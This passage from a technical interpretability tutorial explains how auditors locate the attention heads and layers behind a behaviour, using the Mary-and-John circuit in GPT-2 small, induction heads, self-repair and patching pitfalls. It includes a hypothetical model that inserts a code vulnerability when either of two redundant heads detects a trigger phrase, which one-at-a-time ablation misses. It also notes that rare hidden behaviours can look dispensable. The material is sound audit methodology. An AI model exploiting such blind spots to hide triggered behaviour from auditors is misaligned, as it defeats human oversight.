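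The same thing happens with a head that MAPS reads correctly. Head 11 in layer 8 of GPT-2 small (counting from zero) has a name-copying score of 0.88, computed from its weights. When Elhelo and Geva ran the model on "This is a document about" followed by a name, the head promoted the name in only 23% of cases. This rose to 92% when the prompt first gave two examples of a name being repeated. The head is one of several name-copying heads that Wang and colleagues had not identified. When Elhelo and Geva forced these heads to attend only to the name, the scores from running the model closely matched the scores from the weights. So the heads' OV matrices do copy names, but an auditor who tested this head with only the first prompt would have seen it do so less than a quarter of the time.

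## Finding which heads and layers a behaviour depends on

An auditor can't tell from the weights alone whether a head attends to a given token, or whether the model's answer would change if the head didn't, because both depend on the prompt and on the other heads. The auditor has to run the model and observe or change what happens inside it.

The sentence about Mary and John is the example throughout. Researchers call the task indirect object identification. In 2022, Wang and colleagues traced GPT-2 small's answer from the output back to the first layer, with figures for each step. The study and the model, which was released in 2019, are both old, but the methods are still used on much larger models.

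### Choosing a comparison

The correct next word in the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". A simple procedure gives this answer: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. To measure how well the model does this, Wang and colleagues subtract the logit for "John" from the logit for "Mary". This margin averages 3.56 over their sentences, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

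Most of the methods also need a second prompt. Wang and colleagues pair each sentence with one that has the same template but three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Peter went to the store, Susan gave a drink to". No name occurs twice in this second sentence, and it has no single right answer.

The choice of second prompt determines what the experiment can find. If the second prompt only changed the last "John" to "Mary", the right answer would flip, and the experiment would pick out heads that decide between the two names. With unrelated names, it also picks out heads that carry the names. Neither comparison would reveal a head that only signals that the next word should be a name, because such a head does the same thing on both prompts. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for localisation methods, fixes the second prompt for every example because a different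 one would amount to a different task.

### Direct logit attribution

The method that needs the least compute runs the model once, without changing it. The auditor takes the vector that each head adds at the last position and multiplies it by the difference between the unembedding columns for "Mary" and "John". The result is the head's direct contribution to the margin, up to the final normalisation, and one run gives it for all 144 heads. Wang and colleagues applied the same kind of projection to the three Name Mover Heads and found that the more a head attended to a name, the more it raised that name's logit (correlation above 0.81). The method misses any head that affects the margin through a later head.

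It also gives a noisy picture when the auditor is looking for a topic instead of one answer. In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) collect a head's outputs over many prompts and find the token direction in the unembedding matrix that best matches the whole set. They subtract what that direction explains and repeat the search on what remains. In Mistral-7B, an open model with 1,024 heads, the first five tokens for one head were "British", "American", "European", "German" and "English". To search for a particular concept, they allow only the directions for a list of words and rank each head by how much of the variation in its outputs those words explain.

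The ranking was tested by reversing the sign of the chosen heads' outputs while the model answered trivia questions. With eight heads chosen for country names, the score on questions whose answer is a country fell noticeably, and the score on other questions fell more slowly. Reversing random heads from the same layers made no significant difference. Reversing heads chosen by plain attribution (their average logit for country names) lowered both scores equally, so that method had found heads that matter for answering questions in general.

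Basile and colleagues then used a list of offensive words to find heads involved in toxic text. Reversing 32 of them cut the number of toxic responses to 66% of its original level on one set of prompts and 49% on another, while reversing random heads changed it to 113% and 95%. These effects aren't comparable with those of removing a head, because reversing a head's output is twice as large a change as removing it.

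### Ablation

Ablation removes a head's contribution and measures how far the margin or the accuracy falls. It takes one extra run per head per prompt. The main decision is what to replace that contribution with.

Replacing a head's output with zero, called zero ablation, also removes its average output, which later parts of the model may rely on as a constant. Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the margin on an average sentence and 2.3 on this one. Zero ablation removes all 2.3, while replacing the output with its average removes only the 0.3 specific to this sentence. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results and used averages instead.

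An average also depends on the sentences that go into it. In every sentence about Mary and John, one name occurs twice, so an average over such sentences would still signal the duplicate to later heads. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, separately for each template, so that each position kept the same grammatical role.

The average of many vectors may be a vector that the model never produces. Resampling avoids this by using the head's actual output on another prompt. The result depends on which prompt the auditor draws, so the experiment needs many draws. Mueller and colleagues cite several studies that prefer such replacements because they give the head only values it could really have taken.

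### Activation patching

Activation patching uses a chosen pair of prompts and moves an activation from one run to the other. The auditor runs the model on a clean prompt and on a corrupted one and stores the activations. A third run uses the corrupted prompt, except that one head's output comes from the clean run. Everything after that head is recomputed. If $m$ is the margin, the normalised score is

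$$\text{score} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose the corrupted prompt ends "Mary gave a drink to", so that the right answer is now "John". The margin, still "Mary" minus "John", might be 3.5 on the clean prompt and −3.5 on the corrupted one. If patching a head raises the margin to −1.4, the score is (−1.4 + 3.5) / (3.5 + 3.5) = 0.3, so patching the head restores 30% of the difference. A score of 0 means no effect and 1 means full recovery. Scores can also be negative or exceed 1.

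The scores of different heads don't have to add up to 1, and they can change with the direction of the patch. If either of two heads can supply the name alone, patching a clean output from either one into the corrupted run restores the answer, so both score 1. Patching a corrupted output into one of them during the clean run does nothing, because the other still works. If the model needs both heads, restoring only one doesn't bring back the answer, but corrupting either one removes it. An auditor who patches in only one direction can therefore miss heads that matter. Patching can also make a head seem to matter when it doesn't, by changing the output through a route that the model doesn't normally use.

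The prompt has 14 tokens, so patching each of the 144 heads at each position takes 2,016 runs. The extra runs show at which tokens a head's output matters. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) ablated a first-layer head that Qwen2.5-7B relies on to add and subtract clock times. Restoring the head's normal output at the prompt tokens repaired 82% of the damage, while restoring it at the answer tokens repaired 6%. The model therefore depends on this head while processing the question and hardly at all while generating the answer.

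### Path patching and the circuit for Mary and John

If patching a head changes the answer, the auditor still doesn't know which later heads use its output. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, isolates the effect of one head, the sender, on a chosen set of receivers. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on both prompts and store the activations.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output taken from the other prompt and every other head held at its original value. The MLPs are free to respond.
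3. Record what the receivers would have received in that run.
4. Run the original prompt once more, give the receivers the recorded input, let everything after them respond, and measure the margin.

Holding the other heads fixed blocks every route that passes through a third head. Wang and colleagues averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of sentences, so testing all 144 heads as senders to one set of receivers could take up to about 58,000 runs. That many runs is easy on GPT-2 small but takes a lot of compute on a large model.

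"Interpretability in the Wild" first used the logits as the receiver and found the three Name Mover Heads. It then used the queries of those three heads as the receivers, found four more heads, and continued backwards in the same way. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, with both counted from zero.

| Class | Heads | What they do | How they were found |
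|---|---|---|---|
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit | Path to the logits |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names and lower their logits | Path to the logits |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At "to", attend to the second "John" and turn the Name Movers away from "John" | Path to the Name Movers' queries |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first | Path to the S-Inhibition Heads' values and keys |
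| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to the word after the first | Path to the S-Inhibition Heads' values and keys |
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | At the word after the first "John", attend to "John" | Path to the Induction Heads' keys |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Supply the name when the Name Movers are missing | Path to the logits after ablating the Name Movers |

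The paths show that heads are connected, but not what information passes between them. Wang and colleagues investigated this for the four S-Inhibition Heads by activation patching, using the heads' outputs from altered sentences. They first swapped the first two names, which kept the repeated name the same but moved its first occurrence. Patching in the outputs from these sentences lowered the average margin from 3.55 to −0.99. When they instead replaced the names at random and kept the positions the same, the margin fell only to 2.45. The heads therefore mostly pass on where the repeated name first occurred, and to a lesser extent which name it was. With both signals reversed, the margin was −3.16, so these four heads carry nearly all the information that decides between the two names.

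### How much the circuit explains

To measure faithfulness, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average. The margin fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit reproduced 87% of it. But they left all twelve MLPs intact, so the 87% measures the 26 heads and the MLPs together.

A high score also doesn't show that a circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues built a simpler circuit without the backup heads, the negative heads and a few others. Its margin differed from the full model's by only 0.1, while the 26-head circuit's differed by 0.46. Leaving out the negative heads gives a circuit an advantage on this measure, because those heads lower the margin.

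A stricter test is to remove the same heads from the circuit and the full model and check whether the two still behave alike. The 26-head circuit did well when the heads removed were a random set or a whole class. But when Wang and colleagues searched for the sets that would separate the two most, they found one that left a gap of 3.09 between the circuit and the model, nearly as large as the original margin. The researchers couldn't explain the sets they found, which mixed heads from several classes.

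Still, the circuit suggested a way to make the model fail. It works by detecting a repeated name, so repeating both names should disrupt it. Wang and colleagues added a short sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", between the two parts of the prompt. The model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence was about John, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra text alone wasn't the cause. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

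### Induction heads and learning from examples

The simplest known circuit is a pair of heads, a previous-token head and an induction head, which Elhage and colleagues identified from the weights of a two-layer model. Weights are much harder to analyse in larger models with MLPs, so *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. When a token repeats, the head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence and raise that token's logit. An auditor can run this test on any model in a few forward passes.

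Heads 5.5 and 6.9 in GPT-2 small pass the random-token test. In the Mary and John circuit, the S-Inhibition Heads use the output of these two heads as a signal of where "John" first occurred, rather than the two heads copying the next word to the model's output. An auditor who labelled them from the random-token test alone would correctly identify where they attend but misjudge what they contribute to this answer.

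Olsson and colleagues made the much broader claim that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to use what appears earlier in its prompt. They studied 34 models over the course of training and ablated heads more than 50,000 times. The induction heads formed during the same short period of training when in-context learning abruptly improved. They rated their evidence as strong and causal for small models without MLPs, but only medium and correlational for large models.

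Later work overturned much of this for what most people mean by in-context learning, which is performing a task after seeing a few examples of it. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs encode the task that the examples demonstrate. To find the function-vector heads, they used a form of activation patching. They gave the model ten examples with the answers shuffled, replaced one head's output with its average over prompts with correct answers, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. In seven of the twelve models, no head ranked in the top 2% for both kinds.

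But the two scores are correlated, so an ordinary ablation of induction heads also removes some function-vector heads, which encode tasks. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the ablation of each kind while sparing the top 2% of the other kind. In models with over a billion parameters, ablating induction heads then reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as ablating random heads, while ablating function-vector heads still did considerable damage. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds mattered about equally.

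Most of the disagreement arises because the two papers measure success differently. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On this measure, Yin and Steinhardt also found that induction heads matter more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap narrows as models grow. Both papers call what they measure in-context learning, but different heads support each quantity. An auditor who reports that a capability depends on certain heads should therefore name the test used to measure it.

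In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around training step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads had started out as induction heads, but Yin and Steinhardt found none that had changed in the other direction. A head's label may therefore be out of date after more training.

Researchers have found another small group, called retrieval heads, in several models. According to *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026), these heads attend to relevant passages far back in a long text, while most other heads deal with nearby words. They are therefore a plausible cause when a model fails to use something from an earlier page. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (2025) warns that ablating the wrong heads can leave retrieval broken in a way that passes noise or misleading information to the rest of the model. It proposes choosing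 heads by analysing their weights before running the model.

### Gradient approximations and automated search

Wang and colleagues chose each set of receivers by hand. To automate the search, researchers treat the model as a graph. Its nodes are the embedding, the heads, the MLPs and the output, and an edge connects each node to every later node that reads from it. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges if a head's query, key and value count as separate inputs. Patching the edges one by one requires running the model once per edge for each pair of prompts.

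ACDC, which Arthur Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, works backwards from the output, testing one edge at a time. It replaces the value passed along the edge with the value from the corrupted prompt, and deletes the edge if the output changes by less than a chosen threshold. Earlier deletions stay in place during later tests. The remaining edges form the circuit. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit, and there is no uniquely correct threshold.

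Attribution patching replaces the thousands of runs with calculus. The gradient of the margin with respect to an activation $a$ shows how fast the margin changes when $a$ changes slightly, so the effect of a full patch is roughly

$$\Delta m \approx (a_{\text{corrupted}} - a_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

One run on each prompt and one backward pass give the estimate for every edge. But the estimate fails when the margin is strongly nonlinear in the activation. Suppose the margin equals the activation up to 1 and stays at 1 beyond that. If the clean activation is 3 and the corrupted one is 0, a real patch lowers the margin by 1, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so the estimate is zero. Integrated gradients reduce the error by averaging the gradient at several points between the two values. Five evenly spaced points (0.3, 0.9, 1.5, 2.1 and 2.7) give an estimated drop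 of 1.2, with about five times as much computation.

Other methods learn a mask over all the edges, with a penalty for each edge they keep. Information flow routes, a method that uses less compute, selects edges without intervening on the model. It keeps an edge if the vector one node writes is similar to the vector the next node reads.

Mueller and colleagues compared these approaches on four tasks. For each method, they built circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and computed a faithfulness score for each:

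$$f = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{empty}}}{m_{\text{model}} - m_{\text{empty}}}$$

The score $f$ has the same form as the patching score, with "empty" meaning the model with every component ablated. The table gives part of the results, measured as the average distance between $f$ and 1 over all sizes, so lower is better. The first three columns are for indirect objects, and the last is for a harder set of school science questions.

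| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Llama-3.1 8B | Llama-3.1 8B, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of edges | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| Attribution patching of edges | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| With integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Attribution patching of whole nodes | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – |
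| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.76 |

Exact patching was too slow to run on Llama, and even on the small Qwen model it did far worse than its approximation. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples because the method is so slow, and that testing edges one at a time poorly predicts the effect of removing many at once. Circuits made of whole heads and MLPs scored badly because including a node counts as including all its outgoing edges. A list of important heads is therefore a much less compact account of a behaviour than a list of connections.

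The low scores are less impressive than they look, because each score is an average over circuit size, and circuits with fewer than 1% of the edges make up only 1% of that average. A method could fail completely on all of those circuits and its score would worsen by only 0.01. A score of 0.01 in Llama therefore doesn't show that anyone has found a circuit small enough to read.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition held later that year on the same benchmark. One team resampled the training examples and discarded edges whose estimated effect kept changing sign, and another averaged the scores of several methods. Both matched or slightly improved on the best earlier results in most of the cases they entered. A third team scored complete paths from input to output. Its method scored 0.02 on indirect objects in GPT-2 small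 but a much worse 0.57 in Qwen, so success on the field's usual example did not carry over even to another small model.

### Capabilities that rest on a few heads

An auditor may care more about a broad capability, such as solving maths problems, than about one type of sentence. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for small sets of heads that such capabilities need. An exhaustive search that picks the five most important of Llama-3.1 8B's 1,024 heads one at a time takes 5,120 evaluations. Instead, they set random groups of heads to zero, recorded the accuracy each time, and fitted a regression that gives most heads a coefficient of zero. With 100 evaluations, they found five heads whose removal cut accuracy on school maths problems by 48 percentage points, compared with 55 for the five found by exhaustive search.

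The regression assumes that the effects of removing heads add up, so it will underrate heads that can compensate for one another. It is also unreliable about exactly which heads matter most. With 100 evaluations, on average only a third of its top five heads were also in the top five found by ablating each head separately. This matters less than it seems, because two heads account for most of the loss in performance, and removing just those two lowers it by 35 points. Earlier work on arithmetic found that one of them tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second.

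The next table gives the average loss in accuracy over three repetitions, in percentage points, after removing the five heads found for each task. Accuracy on general benchmarks never fell by more than 3.7 points.

| Model | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 22.8 | 6.9 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 40.8 | 10.4 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 40.6 | 11.7 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 31.7 | 49.0 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 60.5 | 34.9 |
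| Qwen-2.5 14B | 23.3 | 36.0 |

Bair and colleagues conclude that larger models concentrate their capabilities more strongly. The Llama figures tend to support this, but among the Qwen models the largest lost the least performance in maths and the smallest lost the most in code.

The heads are necessary for these tasks but not sufficient. When Bair and colleagues kept a task's heads and removed most of the others, the model performed poorly. Quirke cites the study as showing that one to five heads "can suffice" for a capability, but this check found the opposite. His own search covered arithmetic, dates and similar tasks in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In 13 of 18 combinations of model and task, he found a set of up to five heads whose removal damaged mainly that task, so such sets are common, but an auditor can't assume that a given behaviour has one.

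Some heads affect almost everything a model does. Removing one head in the second layer of Llama-3.1 8B cut maths accuracy by 81 points and general accuracy by 38, and the model began to repeat itself. An auditor who tested only maths would have mistaken this head for the model's most important maths head. Bair and colleagues filtered out such heads before reporting their results.

The format of a test can cause a similar mistake. In the two smaller Llama models, Bair and colleagues looked for heads behind hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Removing one head reduced accuracy to chance both on questions about this knowledge and on a general knowledge test with the same multiple-choice format, but left other language abilities intact. The head probably helps the model answer multiple-choice questions, and removing it may not affect the hazardous knowledge. In the 8-billion-parameter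 model, they found that this knowledge was only weakly localised. Bair and colleagues also cite work that traces safety behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, to small sets of heads and neurons.

*Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) reports that ablating a small, well-chosen set of attention heads can significantly improve a model's performance on a given task without further training. The Negative Name Mover Heads are an early example, since removing them raises the circuit's margin. A list of only the heads whose removal lowers accuracy therefore leaves out other heads that affect the answer.

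### Whole layers

In the best-known experiment on layers, from 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL factual prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", whose answer is "Seattle". They added random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" so that the model no longer gave the right answer. Then they restored the clean activation at one position and one layer and measured how much of the probability of "Seattle" came back. This method, which they called causal tracing, is activation patching with noise in place of a second prompt. Restoring MLP outputs in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject, had a particularly strong effect. Basile and colleagues summarise this line of work as showing that models encode facts mainly in the MLPs of the middle layers, though that doesn't mean those layers are the best place to edit a fact.

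Restoring activations locates a behaviour only coarsely. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15 also restores everything earlier layers wrote there, so recovering the behaviour this way doesn't show that layer 15 computed anything the behaviour depends on. Restoring only MLP outputs is more specific, but Meng and colleagues restored several neighbouring MLPs together, each with thousands of neurons.

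When Wang and colleagues ablated the MLPs of GPT-2 small one at a time, only the first mattered much for the Mary and John sentences. Without it, the model scored the wrong name higher than the right one. Removing the other eleven together brought the average margin to −1.1, so the model depends on them collectively even though it works without any one of them. In 2024, Vedang Lad, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark deleted single layers from several language models and swapped neighbouring ones. The models kept most of their accuracy, and changes to the early and final layers did the most damage.

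Two layers can change places, which suggests that neighbouring layers often make small, similar adjustments to the residual stream instead of performing fixed steps in sequence. Either layer may still be important, because a change that barely affects accuracy on ordinary text can have a large effect on rare inputs. A layer could be essential to a hidden behaviour that appears once in a million prompts and still look dispensable in all of these tests. Deleting a layer also removes a dozen or more heads and an MLP together. If the behaviour disappears, the auditor still has to find out which of them produced it, or whether the later layers failed because their input was unlike anything they received in training.

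## Testing whether a located head does what is claimed

The three Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small copy "Mary" to the output, and replacing the direct contribution of any one of them sharply lowers the margin between "Mary" and "John". But when Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once, the margin fell by only 5%, because other heads supplied the name instead.

An ablation can badly understate what a head does in the intact model. Other experiments make a component appear to have a role it doesn't have. An auditor needs to know how each error arises before relying on a claim about a head.

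### Self-repair

A head's direct effect is the amount its own output adds to the logit of the right token. Its total effect is the change in that logit when the auditor ablates the head and lets everything after it respond. If nothing later responded, the logit would fall by exactly the direct effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the discrepancy:

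$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

Here $\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured how later layers compensate when an attention layer is ablated. They used a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 factual prompts, and ablated one whole attention layer at a time, not single heads. In their main example, ablating layer 18 made the attention heads in layer 20 contribute much more to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. The late MLPs normally lower the logit of the model's top answer, and they lowered it less when an attention layer that promoted this answer was ablated. For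 the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads come from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so favors networks with redundant parts. But Chinchilla showed self-repair even though DeepMind trained it without dropout. Dropout is therefore not necessary for self-repair, though it may still contribute in GPT-2.

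Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads on ordinary text and found self-repair, in which later layers compensate for the missing head, across several families of models. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from one token to the next, even for the same head. Sometimes later components overcompensated, so that ablating a helpful head made the right token more likely. An auditor therefore can't correct for self-repair by multiplying every ablation score by a fixed factor.

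Some of the repair doesn't involve any later head or neuron. The final layer normalisation divides the residual stream by its spread. Removing a head's output usually shrinks the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains counts for slightly more. If $S$ is the scale before the ablation and $S'$ the scale after it, and no other component responds, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

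Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism offsets roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, but they treat the figure as a rough indication.

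The problem is worst with zero ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, the scale shrank 100% of the time with zero ablation, 99% with average outputs and 91% with outputs from other text. Rushing and Nanda advise auditors to avoid zero ablation or to hold the scale fixed.

Individual neurons can also hide a head's effect. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head removes both contributions and the logit falls by 0.3. The head's direct effect is 1, and its total effect is 0.3. In Llama-7B, Rushing and Nanda found that a single neuron often made up for at least a tenth of one head's direct effect. In Pythia-160M, they found that the neurons responsible changed from prompt to prompt, so an auditor can't identify them once and correct for them on every prompt.

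Rushing and Nanda's work also implies that "backup" describes what the eight Backup Name Mover Heads do in one family of sentences, not a permanent function. They report that backup heads also move names in ordinary text, and that these heads start doing so on the Mary and John sentences if they receive the residual stream that the Name Movers normally read. Even before any ablation, Wang and colleagues had seen four of the eight heads behave much like ordinary Name Movers. Another two copied both names equally, one favoured the first "John", and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses.

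One possible explanation is that many heads can do the same job, and the earliest one to do it leaves a signal that the job is done. If that head is missing, the next capable head takes over. Rushing and Nanda present this as speculation and mention evidence against it, including their impression that later components don't make up for missing induction heads or previous-token heads.

### When either of two heads is enough

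Suppose a model inserts a vulnerability into code whenever head A or head B detects a trigger phrase. Either head is enough.

| Heads ablated | Vulnerability inserted? |
|---|---|
| None | Yes |
| A | Yes |
| B | Yes |
| A and B | No |

If heads A and B can each do the job alone, an auditor who ablates one head at a time will give both a score of zero, the same as heads unrelated to the behaviour. Testing pairs would reveal them, but a model with 4,096 heads has 8,386,560 pairs. At 100 runs a second, testing every pair on a single prompt would take about 23 hours. If three heads could each do the job, the auditor would have to test 11.4 billion triples, which would take more than three and a half years.

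Wang and colleagues found the backup heads with far less computation by searching again after ablating the Name Movers. This works only if the auditor has a head to start from. Direct attribution can find one if it writes directly to the logits, and patching clean outputs into a corrupted run can also find one. Reading the weights can also suggest candidates, since an OV matrix doesn't change when another head is ablated. Elhelo and Geva's method identified six of the backup heads this way, without ablating anything.

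The example also shows why a behaviour may not have a unique circuit. A alone reproduces the behaviour perfectly, and so do B alone and the two together, so a faithfulness score can't distinguish between them. Wang and colleagues therefore add a test of completeness. Let $M$ be the full model, $C$ the circuit and $F$ the average margin. For every set $K$ of heads in the circuit, the incompleteness score

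$$\left|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\right|$$

should be small. If the proposed circuit contains only A, the auditor can choose $K$ to be A. The circuit is then empty and does nothing, but the model still has B and behaves as before, so the large gap exposes the missing head. This is the test that the 26-head circuit failed when Wang and colleagues searched for the most damaging sets.

A circuit can also contain heads that it doesn't need. To rule this out, Wang and colleagues tested each head by looking for a set of other heads to remove first, so that removing the tested head would then change the margin. In the example, B passes because removing it changes the margin once A is gone. All 26 heads in the Mary and John circuit passed, although removing some of them changed the margin by only about 1% of its original size.

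### Patching part of an activation

The output of a head or an MLP usually carries several kinds of information, so researchers often patch just one direction of it. If $a_A$ and $a_B$ are the activations on two prompts and $v$ is a direction of length one, patching from A into B along $v$ gives

$$a_{\text{patched}} = a_B + (a_A \cdot v - a_B \cdot v)\,v$$

Distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to find a direction $v$ for which the patch changes the answer as intended. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that the search can find a direction the model doesn't normally use.

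They start with a network that outputs whatever number it receives. For input $x$, its three hidden units are $h_1 = x$, $h_2 = 0$ and $h_3 = x$, and its output is

$$0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

The output is $2h_2 + h_3$, and $h_2$ is always zero, so only $h_3$ carries the input to the output. Input 1 gives the hidden values (1, 0, 1), and input 5 gives (5, 0, 5). If we patch the second set into the first, but only along the direction that mixes $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally, we add 2 to both units and get (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch succeeds completely without changing $h_3$, because it uses a difference in $h_1$, which normally has no effect, to change $h_2$, which is normally constant.

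This can happen in real MLPs. In GPT-2 small, an MLP's output matrix turns 3,072 neuron activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 directions in the activations have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues searched the layer 8 MLP for a direction that carries the order of the names in the Mary and John sentences. This MLP lies between the S-Inhibition Heads and the Name Mover Heads, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for it. The table compares patches to this MLP with patches to the residual stream after the same layer. A fall of more than 100% means the average margin favours the wrong name.

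| What they patched | Fall in margin | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

For the residual stream, "disconnected" means that the Name Movers' queries do not depend on that part. Removing the disconnected part made little difference, which suggests that the model uses this direction. The MLP result is much less convincing. Patching the whole MLP replaces everything that any direction in it could carry, yet this slightly increased the margin. Makelov and colleagues even found a more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the search can succeed in an untrained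 component.

Heads are less prone to this problem. The output matrix of a GPT-2 head turns 64 numbers into 768, so changing its input in any direction normally changes its output, although some of what the head writes may still have no effect on later components.

Several of the researchers who developed distributed alignment search argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) that these results are facts about how the network represents information, not illusions. Activations vary with the input, and this variation can include directions that the next matrix ignores.

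They also claim that the test for disconnected parts rejects $h_3$, the direction that everyone accepts. The part of $h_3$ that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching from input 5 into input 1 along this vector gives 1.8 instead of 5. But the patching formula requires a vector of length one, and this one is shorter. Rescaling it first gives 5. The same is true of the suspicious mixture of $h_1$ and $h_2$, so the test can't distinguish the two directions in this network. Patching whole units does distinguish them, because replacing $h_1$ and $h_2$ completely leaves the output at 1, while replacing $h_3$ changes it to 5. For the same reason, the whole-MLP patch is the most informative comparison in the GPT-2 experiment.

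Wu and colleagues also object that flipping 4.2% of answers amounts to finding no relevant structure. In their own work, they often see success rates around 85%. Makelov and colleagues argue that the change in margin matters more, because several components contribute to the same signal, and three with an effect this large would together reliably change the answer.

Much of the disagreement is about what the experiment should establish. If the aim is to control the model, the patch doesn't have to work through a route the model normally uses. But an auditor who claims that a component produces a behaviour needs evidence from the route the model uses when nobody intervenes.

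### Results that depend on the method

The 46.7% and 4.2% come from the same experiment. A typical margin is 3.5, and lowering it by 46.7% leaves about 1.9. The odds in favour of the right name fall from about 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1, which is a large change, but the right name is still more likely. The direction will therefore look important if an auditor reports only the margin, and almost useless if they report only flipped answers.

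Patching results also depend on how researchers corrupt the prompt, which metric they use and how many neighbouring layers they patch together, according to work Quirke cites, including a 2024 study by Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda. An auditor can easily try a second metric or a second kind of corrupted prompt. If a head matters under only one metric or one kind of corrupted prompt, the claim should include that condition.

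Results also vary between samples. According to Quirke, Maxime Méloux and colleagues found in 2025 that effects measured on single inputs vary so much that standard methods can produce different circuits after small changes to the inputs or settings. Suppose a head raises the margin by 0.3 on average, with a standard deviation of 1 between prompts. With 25 prompts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.7, so the auditor can't rule out an average effect of zero. With 400 prompts, the interval narrows to about 0.2 to 0.4.

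Searching through many heads makes chance findings more likely. If none of a model's 1,024 heads had any effect, about 26 would still appear to help at the usual 95% confidence level. The auditor should therefore measure the chosen heads again on prompts that weren't used to select them. Even if the effect holds up, the explanation for it may fail on new kinds of input.

### Where a fact is found and where to edit it

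Kevin Meng and colleagues, who traced facts to the middle MLPs of GPT-2 XL, introduced an editing method called ROME. It adds a rank-one matrix to the output weights of one MLP, changing the MLP's response to "Eiffel Tower" so that the model answers "Rome" instead of "Paris". A layer where causal tracing located the fact might seem the obvious place for the edit.

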